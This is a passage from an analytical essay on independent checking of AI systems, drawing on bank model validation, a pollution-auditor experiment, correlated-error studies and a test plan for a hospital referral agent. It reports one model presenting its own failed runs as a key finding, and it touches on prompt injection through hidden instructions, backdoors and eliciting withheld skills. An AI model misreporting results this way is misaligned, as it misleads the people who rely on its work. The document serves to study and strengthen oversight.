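The US standards agency NIST asks for less. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts "who did not serve as front-line developers" of the system. An engineer from another team could qualify, even if they report to the same manager as the developers and their bonus depends on the system's launch. Like the peer review at the Singapore banks, this may be enough for low-stakes systems, but it covers only part of technical independence and leaves out the other two kinds.

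### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether financial independence changes what checkers report, because organisations that pay for independent checks differ in other ways from those that don't. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues avoided this problem by running a randomised experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

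Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire auditors, who measured emissions in three seasons of the year and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. They concluded that auditors often skipped measurements.

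The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The old rules continued at 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

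Near the end, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. For 73% of the plants, auditors had reported readings in a narrow band just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that band.

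Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore can't explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator kept those for readings far above the limit. A few extreme readings under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be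 chance.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have weaker evidence that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, because reported pollution under the new rules jumped when that pay began. They also expected the changes to depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, whatever the repeat measurements showed.

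The experiment is strong evidence that competent checkers report differently when the company they check no longer chooses and pays them and someone checks their work. It is weaker evidence about AI, partly because pollution is easy to measure again. A second laboratory can sample the same chimney a week or two later, but no instrument can confirm an evaluator's judgement that a chatbot is safe. An AI scheme could more easily pay evaluators from a central fund than tie their pay to accuracy.

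### Structure or rigour?

American bank supervisors put less weight on formal separation. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve writes that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". It still expects challengers to be independent enough to stay objective, and it warns about conflicting incentives between reporting lines, such as those of developers and validators. But a bank with little separation between its developers and validators can argue that the validators' reviews are thorough and their judgement is sound.

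This approach can help when a small bank has only a few people who understand its models, because a separate department without modelling skills could produce tidy reports without finding any problems. IEEE also accepts internal checkers when their knowledge of the system matters more than an outsider's objectivity.

Researchers who write about AI evaluation want firmer rules. Brundage and colleagues consider a company's internal auditors "insufficiently independent to provide credible assurance" on their own. They want to bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and to require a waiting period before people who move between auditors and AI companies can work on audits. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) would also stop companies from choosing their evaluators.

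The Gujarat experiment gives some support to both sides. The auditors' formal position mattered, since the same firms behaved differently when the plants stopped hiring them. But the new rules also provided funding for proper measurements and required the results to be checked, which made the work more rigorous. Formal position and rigour are hard to separate because a checker's incentives affect how carefully they work.

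I think much of the disagreement depends on who loses if the check is wrong.

A bank loses money if its loan model overestimates repayments, so it has a reason to want an accurate review. A factory in Gujarat gained from a false pollution report, while its neighbours breathed the smoke. AI developers fall somewhere between the two. A dangerous model could bring them lawsuits and lose them customers, but other people would suffer most of the harm from a biological attack, for example. The supervisors' flexible approach is therefore easier to defend when a bank would bear the losses itself than when the public would be harmed. A bank is in much the same position as the factory when its model wrongly rejects good applicants, because the applicants bear much of the harm.

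It also matters who can judge the rigour of a review. A bank's directors and supervisors can read the validators' working papers, but the public usually can't read an AI evaluator's confidential ones. The public can more easily find out who chose the evaluator and who paid.

Incentives can also differ within one organisation. In a 2011 study cited by Duflo and colleagues, Griffin and Tang found that a credit rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Separate teams under one employer can therefore reach different conclusions, as long as one of them doesn't depend on pleasing the client.

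### Who should choose and pay the challenger?

Credit ratings are the usual example of the risk in letting companies choose their own checkers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues argue that AI evaluators are also tempted to be lenient, because lenient evaluators are more likely to win repeat business.

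A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator, who may still hope for the next contract. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other fields have limited each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator would need at least seven equally large clients to stay below 15%, which is difficult when only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could earn fees from other kinds of work.

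Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would make AI companies pay into a common fund. A separately governed administrator would choose a qualified evaluator for each job and pay for completed stages of the work. A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't pick a replacement. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, because paying for more failures would reward them for padding their reports with trivial ones. All four researchers belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation, a field that would probably grow under such a law.

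Some existing bodies already separate payment from control to some degree:

| Body | Who pays | How much control the payer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| UK Financial Conduct Authority's "skilled person" reviews | The firm under review | The regulator can appoint the reviewer itself or let the firm do so |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and the motor industry | Independent committees evaluate the research |
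| Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | Meta can't take the money back, but the board depends on it for more |

A common fund may be harder to run for AI than for pollution because AI evaluators specialise. The auditors in Gujarat did similar work, so the researchers could assign them at random. According to Brundage and colleagues, Apollo Research focuses on deception by AI models and SecureBio on biological risks, and probably only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. An administrator could choose at random among the evaluators qualified for a job, but some jobs may have only one. Brundage and colleagues call the evidence on alternative payment models limited and don't recommend a particular one, although they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

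Evaluators can also depend on a developer for access. An evaluator who publishes harsh findings may not get to test the next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this risk can pressure evaluators even if nobody threatens them. A philanthropic grant would remove the need for the developer's money, but the evaluator would still need the developer's permission to test its models.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to whoever supplies the computing power, data and funding for a test. In a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models, so it is unclear whether it could have repeated the tests to check the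 results.

Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects. Teams that designed a test but didn't control the resources to run it were at most partly independent. This is partly because the researchers' definition of independence includes being able to keep testing without a provider's approval. But the definition is reasonable, because an evaluator that can't repeat a test has trouble defending a disputed result.

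### Why two checks can miss the same flaws

Suppose a developer's tests miss 10% of the flaws in a system, and an honest outsider's tests also miss 10%. If the two sets of tests miss flaws independently, together they will miss 1% of the flaws (10% × 10%). Out of 1,000 flaws, the developer's tests miss 100, and the outsider's tests find 90 of those.

But some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose 90% of the flaws are easy, and each check misses only 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each check misses 91% of those. Each check still misses 10% overall:

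0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10

Even if the two checks are independent for any given flaw, the share that both miss is now:

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 0.083

Both checks miss about 83 of the 1,000 flaws, so the outsider finds only about 17 of the 100 that survive the developer's tests. Nearly all of those 100 flaws are hard for both the developer and the outsider to detect. This overlap occurs even though neither side copies the other's work or hides a result.

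The general formula is:

share both miss = (average miss rate of the first check × average miss rate of the second) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the two checks tend to miss the same flaws. In the example it is 0.073, and adding 0.01 gives 0.083.

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a version of this formula for programs that separate teams write to the same specification but that may still fail on the same inputs. When both teams work in the same way, the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. On average, then, two such programs fail together at least as often as independent programs would, and more often whenever some inputs are harder than others. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the formula to teams that use different methods. The covariance can then be negative, because inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for the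 other. Littlewood and others later applied the same reasoning to methods of finding faults.

The table shows what this means for the example. Each check misses 100 of the 1,000 flaws in every row.

| How the second check compares with the first | Flaws that both miss |
|---|---|
| It finds the same flaws hard | 83 |
| What it finds hard is unrelated to what the first finds hard | 10 |
| The flaws it finds hard are all easy for the first | 2 |

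Shared blind spots also make it difficult to tell how many flaws remain. Engineers sometimes estimate the total from the overlap between two checks, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. They multiply the number of flaws found by one check by the number found by the other, then divide by the number found by both. If a system has 1,000 flaws and two independent checks each find 900, they have 810 in common, and the estimate is 900 × 900 ÷ 810, or 1,000, which is correct. If the same flaws are hard for both checks to find, they have about 883 in common and the estimate is about 917. The two checks together have found about 917 flaws, so the engineers would conclude that almost none remain, when about 83 do.

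A lower detection rate also reduces the value of a check. The earlier credit model had a 5% chance of a $30 million flaw. If the bank repairs everything the challenger finds, a challenger who finds 90% of such flaws is worth $1.35 million, and one who finds 17% is worth about $255,000. A bank that knew only that the challenger finds 90% of flaws in general would greatly overestimate the check's value if the rate for this kind of flaw were 17%.

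### The experiment with 27 programs

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether programs written separately also fail independently. Some engineers had proposed running several versions of critical software side by side and taking a majority vote, which works best if the versions rarely fail together. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared their answers with a reference program's.

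Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on only about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. As many as eight failed on the same input.

Their counts also show how much a second version would help. An average pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, which is roughly 36 times as many as independence would predict but about 54 times fewer than a single version failed on average. A second version was therefore very useful, although much less so than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

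Supporters of the voting method, including Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped develop it, objected that students had written the programs, that the problem was small and that the development process lacked the discipline the method requires. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had not concluded that the method was useless. A NASA-sponsored experiment published in 1991, with 20 programs from four universities, also found more shared failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently. The criticisms are good reasons not to apply the factor of 36 to professional software, but they don't show that separate teams make unrelated mistakes.

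Both experiments studied people who write programs, which is a different job from reviewing them for flaws. But reviewers, like programmers, have similar training and face the same difficult cases, so it would be surprising if their errors were independent.

### When AI does the checking

AI models now do some of the checking of other AI models, such as grading thousands of answers. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures where feasible, which saves time and makes audits more consistent. If a challenger uses a rival company's model for this work, that model may not be fully independent of the developer's, because AI companies train their models on much of the same public text and with similar methods.

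*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Elliot Kim and colleagues, examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models chose at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, two wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had a common design. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

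Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, because good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. The 60% figure also covers only cases where both models were wrong, so it doesn't measure how often one model would catch the other's mistake. It does show that agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated sources.

Another 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, which is a more direct problem for checkers. It also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. These results need repeating with the much stronger models released since, but neither paper gives a reason to expect that better models will make more varied mistakes.

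A challenger can reduce the problem by using checks that don't rely on a model's opinion. If an AI system writes software, the challenger can run the software. If the system summarises medical records, a clinician can compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals. People make mistakes too, but they are less likely to make the same ones as a model.

### Different methods and data

Hiring a challenger from outside the company does little to catch errors that the challenger shares with the developers. If brokers coach loan applicants to overstate their incomes, as in the earlier example, an outside firm that reruns the analysts' tests on the same records will miss the problem too. A bank employee who compares a sample of stated incomes with payslips could discover the coaching in a few days. But if that employee works for the head of lending, the finding may never reach anyone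 who can act on it. The bank needs someone who will check the payslips and doesn't depend on the lending department.

The National Research Council wanted independent checkers to form their understanding of a problem without influence from the developers. This is difficult because challengers usually start from the developer's documents. As a compromise, challengers can write down how they think the system could fail before they read the developer's tests, then start with any failures those tests don't cover.

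An organisation can also measure how often its checks miss the same flaws. It might plant 200 known flaws in a copy of the system and have the developers and the challenger search for them separately. If each misses 20 and their misses are independent, they should have about two misses in common. If they have 15 in common, the challenger is adding little and should change its methods. The measurement is probably too optimistic, because people can plant only the kinds of flaws they have already thought of.

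A less accurate check can be more useful if its errors differ from the developer's. In the example with 1,000 flaws, a second check that misses 10% but tends to miss the same flaws as the developer's leaves 83 undiscovered. A cruder check that misses 30%, but whose errors are unrelated to the developer's, leaves only 30. A bank that can add only one check will therefore often learn more from a rough look at the payslips than from having experts repeat its own tests.

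## What must the challenge cover?

A challenge has to cover whatever could make the system fail the people who rely on it. That includes the intended use, the design, the data, the developer's evidence and the system as the customer has installed it. The challenger also needs to run some new tests, check results after release and state which changes would void the findings.

American bank supervisors divide model validation into three parts. Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design and the evidence behind it. In outcomes analysis, they compare its outputs with what happened, and in ongoing monitoring, they check that it still works as conditions change. These checks suit the bank's loan model, which always gives the same applicant the same score and predicts an outcome the bank will eventually observe.

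Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI agent that prioritises referrals. The agent reads a family doctor's letter about a patient, looks up the patient's record, writes a short summary, marks the referral urgent or routine, and books an appointment. A nurse can change the priority. The agent may word its summary differently each time, and several summaries may be equally good. A mistake could leave someone with cancer waiting for months.

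### The intended use and its limits

The challenger first needs a written statement of which patients the agent is for, which decisions it makes and who acts on them. Without this, nobody can say whether a test result is good enough. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misapply it. If the developer says the agent isn't suitable for children, the challenger should send it a child's referral and check that the software rejects it, because a warning in the manual won't stop a busy clerk from submitting one.

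The tests also have to match the use, because a high score on a general benchmark is weak evidence about a particular job. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on this index. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch tested these two models and four others on tasks from its own staff's work, none met its standard for employees.

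*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how an earlier group of models was scored in October. The score is the share of Epoch's requirements for an employee's work that the model's output meets. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, which is still a fail because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Many benchmarks would not expose a mistake like this because they contain only tasks that are easy to grade.

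An overall index can also hide differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee scored GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but below it in software engineering (164 to 167). A company choosing a programming tool by the overall score alone would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

Epoch's own comparison has the same limit. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation. The models might rank differently on another employer's tasks, and a hospital can't tell from Epoch's results how well any of them would sort referrals, so it has to test the agent on referrals.

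### Design, assumptions and data

Bank reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining the main modelling choices, the assumptions, the developers' judgements and the selection of data. For the loan model, they might ask why the analysts left out rent, or why a longer job history lowers an applicant's score. They can read the weight on each item in the formula and decide whether it makes sense.

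Nobody can review a large language model this way, because it has billions of weights and no theory links them to referrals. The Federal Reserve accepts that for some models it may be more practical to use interpretability measures, which estimate what drives an output, or to compare the model with others. Its guidance doesn't cover generative AI, but a challenger can try both methods on the referral agent.

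The challenger can also question the developer's choices around the model, such as its instructions, the records it can open and which decisions are left to fixed rules. For example, a fixed rule could send every letter that mentions coughing up blood straight to a doctor. If the developer has no such rule, the challenger should ask why.

Every design also rests on assumptions. The referral agent's developer may have assumed that the letter contains everything the hospital needs to know, and that a priority stays correct once the agent has set it. But patients can get worse while they wait, so the challenger should find out what the agent does when the family doctor sends a second letter. It might treat that letter as a duplicate and ignore it.

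The challenger needs to know where the data came from, whom they leave out and what the labels mean. Suppose the developer trained the agent on old referrals, using the priorities consultants gave them at the time as labels. If consultants marked fewer patients as urgent when their clinics were full, the agent has partly learned how busy the clinics were. Tests against the same labels won't reveal this. The challenger could ask consultants to prioritise a sample of the old referrals again without knowing how many appointments were free.

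### The developer's evidence

The Federal Reserve wants reviewers to evaluate the quality and extent of the developmental evidence. An accurate result can still be weak evidence for the claim it is meant to support.

Suppose the developer reports that the agent agreed with consultants on 94% of 2,000 past referrals. If only 100 of those referrals were urgent, a program that marked every referral as routine would agree with the consultants on 1,900 of them, or 95%. The agent disagreed with the consultants on 120 referrals. If 40 of those were urgent referrals that it marked as routine, it missed 40% of the urgent patients. The challenger should therefore ask for separate results for urgent patients.

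To judge how much the evidence covers, the challenger can list all the developer's claims and look for a test that supports each one. Claims about average performance usually have plenty of support, but those about rare cases or human review may have none. The challenger should also ask for anything missing from the file, such as failed tests, abandoned versions and cases the team removed. If the developer dropped 300 letters from its test because the scans were hard to read, the 94% doesn't apply to such letters, which the hospital will still receive.

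### New tests and changing answers

In outcomes analysis, a bank compares a model's outputs with real results. One form is back-testing, which the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter describes as comparing forecasts with actual outcomes from a period the developers didn't use to build the model. If the loan model predicted that 4% of a year's borrowers would default and 7% did, the bank knows something is wrong.

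The challenger should choose some of the tests and set their pass marks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to define their own measures and criteria, because an auditor who only confirms the company's chosen results may never test what the company overlooked.

A generative system needs a different kind of outcomes analysis because one run shows only one of its possible answers. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), a trade article for bank risk managers, recommends running the system many times on the same cases and reporting the spread of results. In its example, a system must score at least 0.85 for faithfulness, which measures how closely its answers follow the source material. Over twenty runs, it averages 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The average passes, but if the scores follow a bell curve, about 23% of runs will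 fall below the threshold.

In an average, a harmless slip also counts as much as a dangerous one. If nineteen summaries are excellent and the twentieth leaves out a suspected tumour, whether the hospital should use the agent may depend on the twentieth. Informa Connect therefore wants validators to report the worst cases and weight failures by severity.

Since there is no single correct summary of a letter, the challenger needs another way to grade summaries. Clinicians can first read each letter and list the facts that could change the patient's priority, then count how many of those facts the summary omits and how many facts it invents. They should also check the letter against the patient's record, because a summary can faithfully repeat a doctor's mistake.

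If another AI model does the grading, Informa Connect advises validating it separately by comparing its grades with experts' and checking whether small changes in its instructions alter its grades. This is sensible because AI judges tend to favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

An agent also takes actions, and small error rates add up over a series of steps. If the referral agent takes eight steps for each letter and gets each step right 99% of the time, it will handle about 92% of letters without an error, assuming the errors are independent and it doesn't correct them. The final result can also be correct even if the agent made a mistake earlier. It might book the right appointment after opening another patient's record, so the challenger needs a log of everything the agent did.

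The agent's priorities are harder to compare with later diagnoses once staff act on them, because a patient marked urgent gets treatment sooner and may then do better. The hospital can avoid this by running the agent for a few months without showing staff its output, as one hospital group did with the Epic sepsis model.

### The system as installed

The hospital will use the model with instructions, a booking system, safety filters and staff, so a good result for the model alone doesn't show that the combination is safe. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help cause harm as part of an agent that chains many steps. Strong controls can also make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use. The challenger should therefore test the version that staff will use, with the same settings and permissions.

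The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter called for validating a model's inputs, processing, outputs and reports. Reports are easy to overlook. If the nurse's screen lists referrals alphabetically and shows twenty at a time, an urgent patient named Young may wait until the afternoon even though the agent set the right priority.

Human review needs its own test. A nurse who checks 160 referrals in an eight-hour shift has three minutes for each and will probably read the agent's summary instead of the full letter. If the summary leaves out the tumour, the nurse can't see that the priority is wrong. Planting known errors in a simulated shift would show how many the nurses miss.

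The challenger should also find out what happens when something breaks. If the agent can't reach the patient's record, it could stop and alert staff, or it could guess from the letter alone. The developer may never have tested for this on the hospital's own network.

### Models whose code and data the buyer can't see

The hospital's supplier may refuse to reveal how it trained the agent, and may itself rent the underlying model from another company. Banks often face the same problem. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may not get a vendor's code, data or methodology, but still expects the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. If the bank has had the model customised, its validators should evaluate those changes too.

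A buyer can learn a lot without access to the system's internals. The hospital can send the agent its own letters, then change one fact at a time. Raising a patient's age from 35 to 75 might properly change the priority, but changing the surname shouldn't. Letters that doctors wrote after the supplier finished training the model can't have been in its training data.

Informa Connect also suggests replacing the underlying model with another, where the contract and technology allow it. If the safeguards stop working after the switch, they depended on one provider's model, and an update to that model could break them too.

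Outside tests can't show whether the training data contained a bias that no test letter triggers. Informa Connect concludes that buying a model leaves more risk than building one in house, and that the buyer should explicitly decide whether to accept that risk. The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter suggested ways to limit such risk when a bank can't fully validate a model, such as restricting the model's use or also relying on other models. The hospital might let the agent only write summaries for a year before letting it set priorities.

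A firm still needs these checks when a regulator supervises its supplier. In July 2026, British authorities brought four cloud and technology providers under direct oversight because so many financial firms depend on them. Informa Connect notes that this oversight doesn't show that any particular firm has set up or used the service safely.

### Results after release and changes that void the findings

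Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected after a bank's products, clients or markets change. In a 2011 letter, the Federal Reserve asked for a review of each model at least once a year, but the 2026 guidance sets no minimum frequency. In the same 2011 letter, the Federal Reserve called validation an important check in good times, when risk estimates can become too optimistic and recent data contain few signs of trouble.

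Before release, the challenger should check that the hospital will collect the results it needs to detect the agent's errors. Some errors will surface on their own, for instance when a patient marked as routine arrives in the emergency department, but others will be missed because the patient goes to a different hospital or dies at home. A consultant could reread a random sample of referrals marked as routine each month to look for these errors. If nobody has time for this, the hospital won't know how often the agent is wrong.

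AI systems can change so often that an annual review comes too late. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to include the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. For the referral agent, the challenger might write that the findings apply to one version of the model, with one set of instructions, for adult patients only.

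Informa Connect lists changes that should prompt a new validation. They include:

- an update by the model's provider, even if the provider doesn't announce it
- new instructions, or new documents for the system to draw on
- a kind of input that the earlier tests didn't include
- a wider spread of results, even if the average stays the same
- a new version of the AI model that grades the answers

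To catch unannounced updates, the hospital could run the same 200 letters through the agent every night and look for unusual changes. This won't detect every update, but it costs little and doesn't depend on the supplier.

A change doesn't necessarily void all the findings. If the supplier switches to a new model, the hospital should repeat its tests of priorities and summaries, but the finding that nurses have only three minutes per referral still holds.

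### A plan for the referral agent

The table shows how a challenger could test the main claims about the hospital's agent. All the details are invented, and a real hospital would need to set its pass marks before testing.

| Claim | Developer's evidence | Challenger's test | Result that would count against approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds urgent patients | 94% agreement with past priorities | Consultants sort new letters from this hospital until they have 100 urgent ones, and the agent sorts the same letters | It marks more than two of the 100 as routine |
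| It is fair to all patients | Overall accuracy only | Rewrite letters in poorer English with the same medical facts, and compare errors by age and sex | The priority changes when only the wording does, or one group has far more errors |
| It is consistent | One run per letter | Run each urgent letter 20 times | The same letter is urgent in some runs and routine in others |
| Its summaries are complete | An average score of 0.93 from an AI judge | Clinicians list the key facts in 200 letters before they see the summaries | A summary omits or invents a fact that would change the priority |
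| It stays within its permissions | A list of settings | In a copy of the booking system, send letters with wrong patient numbers or hidden instructions | It changes the wrong record or follows the instructions |
| Nurses catch its mistakes | A written procedure | Plant 50 dangerous errors across two weeks of simulated shifts | Nurses miss more than five |
| The hospital will notice updates | The supplier's promise to announce them | Change the model during the trial without telling the staff who monitor it | Nobody notices within a week |

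The agent could fail every one of these tests even if all the developer's evidence were accurate. A failure needn't end the project. For example, if nurses miss the planted errors because they read only the summaries, the hospital could display the original letter next to each summary and repeat the test.

### Why an audit might cover the whole company

The hospital is buying one product, so its challenge can focus on that product and the people who use it. A company that builds frontier AI runs many models at once, and Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company. An auditor who examined only one system could assess it correctly and still misjudge the company's overall risk.

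An auditor might approve a well-controlled public chatbot while the company's staff use a riskier internal model with wider permissions. The company might also change the filters or tools around a model after the audit, so the version in use is no longer the one the auditor approved. Similarly, a company may protect its public service well but leave its training systems exposed, and a thief who copies the model from those systems can run it without any safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

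They therefore want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that the company didn't mention, and interviews with staff can uncover a habit of cutting corners that doesn't appear in any document.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover four categories of risk, and they compare these with existing rules:

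| Risk category | Example | Covered by the California and New York laws? | Covered by the EU code of practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | A criminal uses a model to carry out a cyberattack | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended system behaviour | An agent permanently deletes critical files | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | A thief copies a model or its users' data | Fully | Fully |
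| Emergent social phenomena | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | No | Partly |

They checked these categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. The categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. This is only modest support for the list, because the database can't include harms that nobody has noticed or that haven't happened yet. The researchers deliberately left out slower effects on society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI. A hospital might want to add skill loss, since its nurses will need to sort referrals themselves if the agent breaks down.

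The case for auditing the whole company rests mainly on plausible ways a narrower audit could mislead people. Brundage and colleagues don't compare the results of broad and narrow audits, and they acknowledge that whole-company audits are hard to achieve. A small team that tries to examine everything may not examine anything properly. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit can focus on one part of a company if its conclusions explain how that part relates to the rest.

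### What the challenger can take from the developer

Repeating every developer test would take time the challenger needs for new ones. A repeat can reveal a coding mistake or a misreported score, but it will usually give the same misleading answer if the test was badly chosen. Running the developer's 2,000 referrals again would produce the same 94% and still would not show how well the system handles urgent patients.

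Repeating a sample of the developer's tests makes more sense than repeating all of them. At the second of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors reproduce some of a company's internal tests to confirm that the company ran them as it described. This can expose careless work and selective reporting, but the auditors have to assume that the tests they didn't repeat are similar.

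Repeating only a random sample of the developer's tests is risky when approval depends heavily on one result. Suppose the developer ran 200 tests and the challenger repeats 20 of them at random. If the developer misreported ten results, the challenger has about a 66% chance of picking at least one of them. If it misreported only one, the chance is 10%. The challenger should therefore always repeat the tests that approval depends on and sample the others.

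The challenger does not need to recheck all of the developer's evidence. It can usually accept the developer's account of which designs it tried, because the developer has little reason to invent it. The challenger can also accept routine results if a mistake would be obvious and harmless. For example, if the developer says the referral agent can process 500 letters an hour, the hospital will soon find out whether that is true, so the challenger can spend the time watching how nurses use the summaries.

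## How deep must the challenge go?

A challenger can examine the right subjects and still learn little if it sees only part of the system, has only a few days, or runs too few tests to reliably catch rare failures. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what outside evaluators need into access to the model, information about it, and time.

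The necessary depth depends on the claim. A single working attack program proves that a model can write one, but showing that a model almost never does something can take tens of thousands of tests.

### What each kind of access can settle

An outsider without early access can test only the released product, so any danger they find has already reached users. The product's filters may also hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave too few results to estimate a rate.

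A challenger with black-box access before release sends inputs and reads outputs. The developer may also turn off the filters, supply a version without refusal training, or reveal the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Black-box testing can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much weaker evidence that an ability is missing, because the challenger may not have found the right prompt. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

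In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the necessary minimum, because it works with any type of model, carries less risk and shows how the actual system behaves. The two positions are compatible. A hospital that wants to know how often its referral agent misjudges letters needs to test it on many letters, and access to the model's weights would add little.

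Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word. Suppose the referral agent answers with one word and has a 2% chance of calling a particular urgent letter routine. Twenty repeat runs would miss this error about two-thirds of the time, but the probabilities would show it immediately. Grey-box access may also let the challenger fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). If a little training brings out a dangerous skill, the model already had the skill but was refusing to use it, and someone else could bring it out too.

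White-box access covers a model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes as it works. Challengers can alter these directly, which sometimes triggers behaviour that no prompt had revealed. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate picture of a model's abilities. It still can't rule out every dangerous behaviour.

Checking claims about the company's conduct requires records and interviews, as in a compliance audit. Training records can show whether the test questions were in the training data, and test logs can show whether the company left out bad runs. OpenAI once told the evaluator METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR had to take OpenAI's word for this, but could have checked it with the full internal reports.

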